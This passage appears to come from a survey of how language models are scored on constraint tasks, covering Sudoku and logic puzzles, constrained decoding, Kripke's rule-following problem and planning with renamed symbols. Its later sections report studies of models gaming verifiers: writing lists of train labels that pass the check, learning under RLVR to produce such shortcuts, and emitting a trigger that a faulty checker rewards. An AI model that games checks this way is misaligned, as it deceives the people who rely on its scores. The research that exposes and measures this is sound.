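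A request often leaves constraints unstated. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, check travel plans against the user's wishes and 21 points of common sense, such as opening hours. They first use a language model to convert the written itinerary into a fixed format, so a conversion error could lower a good plan's score.

### A 4-by-4 Sudoku

In a 4-by-4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once, which makes 12 constraints. The puzzle on the left gives four digits and has exactly one solution.

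```
Puzzle     Solution   Swapped    Relabeled  Alternative
. . . 4    1 2 3 4    2 1 3 4    2 3 4 1    3 2 1 4
3 . . .    3 4 1 2    3 4 1 2    4 1 2 3    1 4 3 2
. 1 . .    2 1 4 3    2 1 4 3    3 2 1 4    2 1 4 3
. . 2 .    4 3 2 1    4 3 2 1    1 4 3 2    4 3 2 1
```

The swapped grid is the solution with the first two digits of the top row exchanged. Those digits share a row and a box, so the row and box constraints still hold, but the first column now contains two 2s and the second column two 1s. The grid matches the solution in 14 of 16 cells and meets 10 of the 12 constraints, but it does not solve the puzzle.

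The relabeled grid replaces every 1 in the solution with a 2, every 2 with a 3, every 3 with a 4 and every 4 with a 1. It meets all 12 constraints but differs from the solution in every cell, including the four given ones. A program that returned one memorized valid grid for every puzzle would also meet all 12 constraints every time. The checker therefore has to treat the given digits as constraints too, as *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) does in its definition of a correct Sudoku. With the four given digits included, the swapped grid meets 14 of 16 constraints and the relabeled grid meets 12.

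If the puzzle gave the 4 in the second row instead of the 3 beside it, the alternative grid would be a second solution. Exact match against the original solution would reject it, and its cell accuracy would be 12/16, lower than that of the incorrect swapped grid.

Benchmark designers avoid this problem in several ways. *SymStep* (2026) uses a constraint solver to find and exclude puzzles with more than one solution. Zhang and colleagues adjust the data behind each task until only one best answer exists, and *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) states tie-breaking rules in the prompt. Without such steps, exact match can test a convention. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (Su and Zhang, 2026) examined a benchmark for placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Its reference answer was always the first solution in dictionary order, so a legal placement later in that order would count as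 a mismatch.

### Constraints met and answers solved

Researchers on travel planning call the share of constraints met the micro pass rate, and the share of plans that meet all of theirs the macro pass rate. If P is the set of plans and C_p the constraints that apply to plan p, then, as *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) defines them,

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \#\{c \in C_p : p \text{ meets } c\}}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\#\{p \in P : p \text{ meets all of } C_p\}}{|P|}.$$

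The terms are not standard. In *ItinBench* (2026), the macro rate is the share of plans whose micro rate exceeds a chosen threshold, which is easier to achieve.

Two sets of plans can have the same micro rate but very different macro rates. Suppose 100 plans have ten constraints each and together meet 90% of them. If every plan breaks one constraint, no plan is fully correct. If ten plans break all their constraints and the rest break none, 90% of the plans are fully correct.

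The micro rate also depends on how the checker's author writes the list of constraints. In the 4-by-4 Sudoku, the two upper boxes together contain each digit twice, so if both boxes and the first row are correct, the second row must be correct too. By the same reasoning, four of the 12 constraints follow from the other eight. A checker with only those eight would accept the same grids, but the swapped grid could score 7/8 (88%) instead of 10/12 (83%). Another author might list the 56 pairs of cells that must differ. Only two of those pairs clash in the swapped grid, so the grid would score 54/56 (96%).

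Constraints that are easy to satisfy raise all scores. A grid of random digits satisfies 75% of the 56 pairs of cells that must differ, on average, but only 9% of the rows, columns and boxes. Bruun and Smart add irrelevant clues to their puzzles, such as the fact that the handball player knows snails are molluscs. A checker that counted these clues as constraints would give every answer credit for satisfying them.

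The score also depends on how the constraints are weighted. Zhang and colleagues group their 21 common-sense checks into eight areas, and a plan earns one-eighth of the score for each area in which it passes every check. A plan that fails only one check therefore scores 7/8, while a plan that fails one check in each area scores 0, even though it passes 13 of the 21.

### How far the scores diverge

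The table below compares partial and whole-answer scores. The Sudoku results come from *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) and *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025). The logic-grid results come from Bruun and Smart, and *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). The shopping and travel results come from Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview date from 2024, and the other models from 2025.

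| Task | Model | Partial score | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 9 by 9 | GPT-4o | 27.5% of cells | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, 6 by 6, hardest puzzles | o1-preview | 57.2% of cells | 40% |
| Logic grid, 2 objects, 3 attributes each | GPT-4o mini | 70% of cells | 36% |
| Logic grid, 4 objects, 5 attributes each | o3-mini, medium effort | 66% of cells | 42% |
| Logic grid, 2 to 6 houses | o3-mini, high effort | 95.7% of cells | 91.7% |
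| Logic grid, 7 or 8 houses | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 14.6% of cells | 0.5% |
| Shopping | GPT-5.2, high effort | 84.8% of products | 54.2% |
| Travel | GPT-5.2, high effort | 85.8% | 35.0% |

Cell scores should be compared with what guessing would achieve. In a logic grid with N objects, a random arrangement that uses every attribute once gets 1/N of the cells right on average. The similar scores of 70% and 66% are therefore different distances above chance, which is 50% with two objects and 25% with four. With seven or eight houses, chance is 12.5% to 14.3%, so 14.6% is hardly better than guessing, unless many answers were missing and scored zero. In Sudoku, a program may score points just by copying the given digits, which would fill 31% of the cells in a 9-by-9 puzzle with 25 given digits.

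The two scores together also show how wrong the failed answers were. If a model solves a share s of equally large puzzles and gets a share c of all cells right, it gets (c − s)/(1 − s) of the cells right in the puzzles it fails to solve. This share is 41% for o3-mini on the grids with four objects and 29% for o1-preview on the hardest 6-by-6 Sudokus, so most of these failures were not near misses like the swapped grid.

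Cell accuracy can be lower than puzzle accuracy, depending on how it is averaged. Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 70.9% of the puzzles with two to six houses but got 54.3% of their cells right. Every solved puzzle has all its cells right, so averaging the cell accuracy of each puzzle would give at least 70.9%. The 54.3% must therefore be the share of correct cells across all the puzzles combined, which gives more weight to the large puzzles that the model rarely solved.

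In the travel tasks, the partial score averages the common-sense score and the share of plans that meet all of the user's wishes. Zhang and colleagues see the drop from 85.8% to 35.0% as a sign that models struggle to combine correct decisions into a coherent plan. Simple arithmetic could also produce it. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.5% over the eight areas of common sense and met all the user's wishes in 83.3% of plans. If failures were independent, the share of perfect plans would be at most

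$$0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 31\%,$$

slightly less than the actual 35.0%. Better evidence for their view comes from 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5, in which they found that problems affecting the whole plan, such as overlapping activities, were the most common kind.

Partial scores can also misrank models. On travel, Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning had a slightly higher partial score than Qwen3-Max with extended reasoning (63.1% vs. 62.8%), but produced about half as many perfect plans (6.7% vs. 13.8%). A single difficult constraint can limit the whole-answer score. In *TravelEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall results of the models tested but stayed within budget in only 31.1% of cases, so at most 31.1% of its plans could have met every constraint.

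The share of fully correct answers varies widely even among related tasks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 88% of the calendar problems, 24% of the meeting problems and 2% of the trip problems in a Google benchmark. The paper argues that all three tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction than to planning.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 problems in scheduling factory jobs, projects, nurses and university courses. GPT-5.5 produced a schedule that met every hard constraint in 55.9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.9%. Yet on plainly worded versions of 470 of the problems, Claude's median was only 0.074 violations per assignment, or about one per 14 assignments. One group of project problems has 740 constraints on average, so a model with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking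 each constraint would still get about half of those schedules wrong.

A nearly empty schedule can avoid every violation, so Sharma and Sharma also report the share of required assignments made. A valid schedule isn't necessarily a good one. On the plainly worded problems, GPT-5.5's valid schedules had a median gap of 4.3% from the best known result, but a few were so poor that the mean gap was 747.1%. If the task is to find the best schedule, the checker has to score the schedule's quality as well as whether it meets the constraints.

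### Seating puzzles that leave several answers open

All these scores are for finished answers. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested whether models could track which answers remained possible. In their puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is in seat 1" rule out some of the six arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain, and a new statement is legal if it is true in at least one of them.

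When the statements left only one possible arrangement, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. The compression test mostly uses puzzles that still have more than one. It checks whether a model treats different lists of statements alike when they lead to the same state, meaning the same set of possible arrangements. For example, "A is in seat 1" leaves the orders ABC and ACB, and adding "B is one seat away from C" leaves the same two. The researchers sampled 100 states, gave the model two lists of statements for each, and asked about five possible next statements. The model failed if it accepted any of them after one list but not after the other.

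GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this test. The highest score in the paper's table was 0.53, for the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 0.40. A model could therefore solve every complete puzzle and still make inconsistent judgments about incomplete ones.

The reason for the inconsistency is less clear. A model that misjudged 16% of statements at random would give matching answers on about 73% of them, and 0.73⁵ is 0.21. So a model can get a low compression score without representing one state as two. But random errors at that rate would still give a recall of about 0.71 for telling different states apart, and GPT-4's recall was only 0.56. It probably made more errors on the statements that distinguish states. The models tested are now old, so the result is more useful as a warning about the method than as a measure of current ability.

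### Legal formats and wrong contents

Software that uses a model's output usually needs it in a fixed format, such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. A schema lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold. Validating an output against a schema is also a constraint check, but it covers only the form. If a user asks for a 30-minute meeting, an output with a duration of 180 minutes still passes.

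Developers can guarantee a legal format through constrained decoding. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out the set A(s) of tokens that can still lead to a valid output after the text s. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)} \quad \text{for } t \in A(s).$$

Where the schema requires a whole number, for instance, the model can't begin a word. Any output that finishes within the length limit is valid, whatever the model has learned. In the two-column game, the same kind of filter would supply all the rules, turning Coin-flip, which ignores the board, into the exact model with perfect scores on every measure. A validity rate under constrained decoding is therefore evidence about the decoder rather than the model.

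Su and Zhang tested diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order, on 900 4-by-4 Sudokus. When the Sudoku rules were not enforced, two models solved 26.9% and 33.7% of the puzzles. When the rules were enforced, both solved 100%, and so did a control that replaced the model's probabilities with equal ones, because the rules and given digits leave only one possible grid. The model's probabilities can affect the score when several answers are valid. In a meeting-planning task, the model LLaDA scored about 21 points higher than a control with random scores, while the model Dream did worse than the control.

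Enforcing a format also doesn't ensure that the fields relate to each other correctly. Su and Zhang had models write JSON records that list some users and then refer to them. With only the format enforced, every record was well formed, but 64% to 73% contained a broken reference. In a test of function calls, every call had arguments of the right types, but only 1.6% of one model's call sequences and 0.8% of the other's ran successfully.

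Enforcing an output format can change the answer. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on 1,000 problems each in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
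| Valid format, correct answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

For software that can only read valid JSON, enforcing JSON made little difference to the share of usable correct answers. It mainly made errors harder to notice. When Ray only requested JSON, the parser would have rejected 38.5% of the outputs. With enforcement, it would have rejected none, although 88.9% were wrong.

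Ray found a larger loss when the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the outputs were valid JSON with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 faulty entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration, including a 30-minute meeting entered as 180 minutes. This is surprising because, if a decoder always picks the most probable token, removing forbidden tokens can't change an output that contained none. The enforcement probably also restricted details that the validity check ignores, such as spacing or the order of fields.

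SmolLM2, however, became more accurate with enforcement, because it did so poorly when Ray only requested JSON. In a smaller study, models got 40.7% of answers correct when they solved the problem before putting the answer into JSON, compared with 26.8% under direct enforcement. Nearly all outputs were valid with both methods. Ray tested no model above 3 billion parameters, so the size of the accuracy loss may differ for larger models.

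### What constraint scores can and cannot show

A correct answer to a large puzzle is unlikely to be a lucky guess. A logic grid with N houses and M attributes per house can be filled in (N!)^M ways, or about 8 million for four houses and five attributes. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that something in the system applied the constraints, provided the answer was not in the training data. It doesn't show that the language model applied them, because the system may include a solver.

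A failed answer shows which constraints the model broke, but not whether it misunderstood them. The model may have understood every clue but failed to find an arrangement that satisfied them all. Skaisgiris and colleagues separated understanding from search by having the language model only translate the clues into formal constraints, which a conventional solver then used to find the answer. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate rose from 70.9% to 92.7% on the puzzles with two to six houses, and from 0.5% to 43.75% on the larger ones. The model could evidently state the rules of many puzzles that it failed to solve alone.

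Limits on output length explain part of the difference. On the larger puzzles, gpt-oss-20b always ran out of tokens before giving a solution, so it scored zero. With the solver and a chance to correct its translation, it solved 84.75% of these puzzles.

The solver can detect some translation errors without a reference answer, because every puzzle in the benchmark has exactly one solution. If the solver finds none, the model has made a clue too strict. If it finds several, the model has missed or weakened one. But a misread clue can lead to a single wrong solution that meets every constraint the model wrote down, and only a checker with the original constraints would reject it.

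## Keeping the rule while changing the names or the size of the task

A model can learn a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every case in a test but differs from it elsewhere, just as a model that misreads a clue can still solve one puzzle and fail the next. The philosopher Saul Kripke posed a famous version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using addition as the example.

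### Plus and quus

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now has to work out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, the answer should be 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The skeptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about the person makes the word "plus" mean addition. Past answers can't be that fact, however many there are, because a version of quus with a higher threshold will always fit them too. The problem isn't a lack of information either. *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that the skeptic lets an opponent cite any fact in the universe, including facts the person doesn't know.

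Someone who evaluates a model from its answers faces a similar problem. The whole numbers from 0 to 56 form 57² = 3,249 ordered pairs, and a model that computed quus would score 100% by exact match on all of them. It would also pass a structural check that examined each sum column by column, since every sum would be correct. The model would fail a test with numbers from 0 to 99, because about two-thirds of the pairs include a number of 57 or more. But a model whose threshold was 100 would still pass, and no finite test can determine which rule a model has learned, however strict its scoring.

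### What the replies offer an evaluator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* uses the term "straight responses" for replies that name a fact that makes "plus" mean addition. The most discussed is dispositionalism, which holds that people mean addition if they are disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too large for anyone to take in. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so they would not always give the answer they should.

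Dispositions are more useful for evaluating a language model than for answering Kripke. If a model always picks its most probable token, its weights determine its answer to every prompt that fits in its input window. So there is a fact about which function it computes on those prompts, and a tester can learn more about that function by trying inputs unlike the training data. But Kripke's point about mistakes still holds. If a model's dispositions defined its rule, it could never get a sum wrong, because any apparently wrong answer would show that it was following some version of quus. An evaluator therefore needs a standard from outside the model to call an answer a mistake.

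On another straight response, non-reductionism, the fact that someone means addition by "plus" is basic and can't be explained by anything simpler. This may be true, but it gives an evaluator nothing to test.

Simplicity seems a more practical answer, since plus is simpler than quus. Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a person but can't tell us what fact the hypotheses are about. That may not matter to an evaluator who only needs a good reason to bet on plus. The bigger problem is that a rule that is simple to write down may not be simple for a network to learn. A network with a fixed number of layers might learn separate patterns for short sums more easily than a procedure that works at any length.

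Kripke offers a reply to the skeptic on Wittgenstein's behalf, though he endorses neither the reply nor the skeptical argument. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarizes the reply as grounding rules in public practice, communal agreement and shared standards of correction. This gives the evaluator an outside standard, because 125 is the answer that people who add would accept after checking. But Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that the practice settles which answer is correct without explaining what ability produces it. They also note that a benchmark is a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases, so it lacks the ongoing correction that a speaker gets from other people.

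Evaluators can go beyond the fixed record by changing something the rule ignores, such as the length of the numbers in an addition problem or the names of the actions in a plan. If such a change makes a model fail, the model was relying on something other than the rule. The rule-extrapolation tests and the random chess openings used the same idea.

### Longer sums

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 50,000 addition problems each, with a maximum number of digits set for each model. They then tested each model on longer numbers and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

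| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

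The three models that were nearly perfect on numbers up to the trained length failed on slightly longer ones. GPT-2 small never learned to add reliably, so its failure on longer numbers is weak evidence about generalization.

Accumulating errors can't explain the collapse. If each digit had a small, constant chance of being wrong, Llama-3.2-1B would still score around 90% with two more digits, but it scored 0.1%. Each model's accuracy also dropped at the length where its training data ended, which differed between models. A general limit on how many digits a model can handle would be unlikely to fall at those points, although training one model with several maximum lengths would be a cleaner test.

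The last row of the table suggests that part of the problem is lining up the digits. The column markers show which column each digit belongs to but contain nothing about adding or carrying, and they raised accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training from zero to 34.2%. Untrained position vectors may likewise explain why some chess models collapsed after move 150. Barman and colleagues count the markers as a success but conclude that the added structure, more than the examples, determined how far the model could extend the rule.

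Other changes helped less. Training Llama-3.2-1B with extra numerical information let a probe read the last digit of the sum from the model's activations with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%. But the model still got only 0.1% of the sums right when the numbers were three or four digits too long.

### Stating the procedure

A model that fails to infer a rule from examples might still follow the rule when the prompt states it. Barman and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt also told the model to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions raised accuracy on short and medium-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

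They also gave models a complete procedure for addition. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result, removes the digits it has used, and passes the new carry to the next step. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2, and carries 1. Then it adds 9, 1 and the carry, writes 1 in front of the 2, and carries 1 again. Writing the last carry in front gives 112. The researchers asked for the state after every step as well as the sum, so they could check whether the model had followed the procedure.

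When the prompt stated the procedure for addition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. At 35 digits, it scored lower with the ordinary prompts: 26% when asked only for the sum and 14% when asked to work step by step. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy with the stated procedure fell from 82% to zero. For most of the models, stating the procedure worked no better than the ordinary prompts.

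Qwen3-32B often reached the right sum without following the procedure. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it removed the digits correctly but wrote a zero at every step. Its last recorded state would have produced 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own written steps. Judged by exact match, the model would appear to have carried out a procedure that it mostly did not follow.

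Barman and colleagues turned off Qwen's extended reasoning for these tests and gave the models no tools. The models were also far from the strongest of 2026, so the results are better evidence about the testing method than about what current models can do.

### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

People who know how to add still make mistakes with 50-digit numbers, and we don't conclude that they were following a different rule, such as quus. A model might likewise know a rule but lack the memory or accuracy to apply it to a long input. This explanation is hard to refute because it can excuse any failure, but it does lead to predictions. If a model knows the rule, its errors should increase gradually with the amount of work, and aids that don't supply the rule should reduce them.

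Some evidence fits the reply well. Barman and colleagues gave models 214 word problems and asked for a formula instead of a number. For example, someone who collects a eggs, eats b, bakes with c and sells the rest at d dollars each earns (a − b − c)d dollars. The models then had to apply their formulas, in a separate request, to a new story with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It applied 181 of them correctly when the numbers were of ordinary size, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. The formulas were correct in both cases, so the extra failures were in the arithmetic.

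Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a similar split in a simpler task. They gave 205 models, including recent ones, a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. Every model whose limit they could measure counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 had a limit of 317. Turning on extended reasoning did not change the median limit across the 77 models tested both ways.

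The wrong answers suggest that the models still kept some track of the count. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. In six models whose activations the researchers could inspect, the early layers still carried a signal that rose with the true count, but the final layers did not turn it into a correct answer. Several models did better on tasks where they could write down a running value and find it again. When the items are identical, a note such as "20 so far" doesn't show which item it refers to.

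But the models' counting also depended on details that are irrelevant to a counting rule. One frontier model could count up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Across 16 models and 11 kinds of string, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in counting limits and the kind of string explained only 6%, so the choice of symbol did not much change which models counted best.

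The reply works less well for the addition models that failed one or two digits beyond their training data, because an error rate that rose gradually with the amount of work would not produce such a drop. The reply also doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's incorrect records for five-digit sums, where each step required adding only two digits and a carry. It works only as a defense of the claim that a model has learned something equivalent to the rule, since a model that fails on long inputs does not obey the rule in all cases, whatever the reason.

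### Planning with meaningless names

A conventional planner works equally well whether an action is called "unstack" or "xq7", because the problem file specifies what each action requires and does. A language model, however, has been trained on text in which the word "unstack" appears in many worked solutions. That may be why Huang and colleagues' models failed when the names were misleading.

Stronger models depend less on the names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains, then made a second version of each problem in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The models had no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. They later extended the study to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

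| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many disguised problems as the best conventional planner, which it could not have done by relying mainly on the vocabulary. But it might still have recognized the puzzles and used what it had learned about them in training. In its written reasoning, it consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. For example, it identified a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, a well-known box-pushing puzzle.

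The results suggest that Gemini did not succeed mainly by recognizing the domains. When the problems were disguised, the number it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognized, and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognized. The drop was seven problems in each group, a slightly smaller share in the second. Gemini also used many more tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them only because it ran out of tokens.

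In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi wanted to separate the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of reading it. They measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its shortest plan, which renaming can't change. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless tokens each time. It solved 27 problems with the ordinary names, then 25, 19 and 15 as the share rose to 75%, and 16 when all the names were meaningless.

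The shortest plans had not changed, so the drop from 27 to 16 must come from the wording. It is less clear what went wrong. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that were impossible in the current state. The checker also rejected any action name from outside the renamed domain, so if the model reverted to "stack", it would have failed even if the move was right. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighboring levels mean little.

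*GenePlan* (2026), which uses a language model to develop plans for whole domains, also reports that removing the names made the model's solutions much worse. But models can follow a rule that conflicts with familiar wording. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with unusual rules to five models, without examples. The models generally changed their output in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, although performance varied widely between models.

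### A rule that lists its examples

A planning model has to solve the renamed problem from scratch. But if a model's answer is itself a rule, a tester can keep the answer and rename the objects it applies to. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to state a short rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one. The instructions require the rule to capture a pattern in the trains' attributes.

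In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer, in the logic notation the task uses, is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

This means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. A model could instead write

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This only repeats the labels from the puzzle. It could never classify a third train.

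Exact match would be a poor test here because a correct rule can be written in many ways. The usual structural check therefore applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. Both answers pass this check, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification.

Their method, isomorphic perturbation testing, adds a second check. A program renames the trains and cars one for one but keeps their colors and other attributes. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, while train1 becomes t2 and its blue car becomes c2. The program then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still sorts the trains correctly, but the list fails because no train is called train0 any more. Helff and colleagues define a shortcut as an answer that sorts the trains correctly before the renaming but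 not after it. The method requires no access to the model's weights or reasoning, and the model answers only once.

They ran 16 models or settings on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the results for the 250 hardest puzzles. Its first percentage column counts both the puzzles the model really solved and those where it used a shortcut, which is the score the ordinary check would give.

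| Model | Passes the ordinary check | Also passes after renaming | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 68% | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 30% | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 5% | 2% | 7 |

By the ordinary check, the small GPT-5-nano would be the best model in the table. After the renaming, it is close to last.

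Some of the lists were easy to spot, such as one from GPT-5-mini that named each eastbound train in turn. GPT-5 produced one that looked more like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has any of several specific cars, one taken from each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide such shortcuts. Their evidence doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since it may only have been putting its answer in the form of a rule, and the researchers could not see its reasoning.

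Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder. The paper reports that 458 of 498 shortcuts were in the harder half of the levels, though its detailed table adds up to 459 of 500. GPT-5-nano produced 368 of them, so the total mostly reflects one small model. But GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, with 70% of its shortcuts at high effort in the hardest quarter. These models evidently understood the task, since they also found real rules for nearly all of the easiest puzzles.

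More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. But high effort also helped it find real rules, raising its true success rate on the hardest puzzles from 8% to 44%.

### Shortcuts and the way models are trained

Helff and colleagues trace the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The eight models they classify as trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts. These were three Ministral models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 and the chat version of GPT-5.

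This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the classification of its models is an assumption. The Ministral models wrote valid logic only 47% to 61% of the time, so they had fewer chances to pass the ordinary check, with or without a shortcut. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always lead to them. OLMo-3.1, which had the same setup as the larger of these two models but more RLVR training, produced 13 shortcuts.

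A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy's reward came from the ordinary check and the other's came from the check on renamed trains. They scored both copies with both checks throughout training.

When the model was trained with the ordinary check, its ordinary score and its score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250. After that, only the ordinary score kept rising, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The copy trained on renamed trains showed almost no gap at any stage. Training with a checker that accepts lists can therefore lead a model to write them, and renaming the trains removes the incentive.

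The experiment doesn't prove that the GPT-5 models learned their shortcuts in this way. It used a single small model, and all the results come from one family of puzzles. Helff and colleagues leave open whether models behave similarly in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. They tested nothing newer than the GPT-5 family, OLMo-3.1 and Ministral-3, so their counts may not hold for the stronger models released since.

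### When a wrong checker does harm

Checkers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right answers at a rate ρ⁻. If its mistakes are random, the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}.$$

With both rates at 20%, J is 0.6. The training signal is weaker than with a perfect checker, but it still favors right answers.

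In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment they describe, Lv and colleagues trained a model with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. In another, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly rewarded answers with a "python" trigger. The model learned to produce the trigger, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

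Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, and these most often differed from the reference in language, format or notation. Checks that test only part of what the designer wants, such as the labels of the trains, tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Rates of exploiting such weaknesses in programs that grade software tool use ranged from 0% to 22.3% across thirteen frontier models. The survey's evidence about training is narrower, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

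A checker can also accept many wrong answers without doing much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write programs for 250 tasks. One group earned rewards by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing about 100 different tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang estimates that the difference is probably at most 0.75 points.

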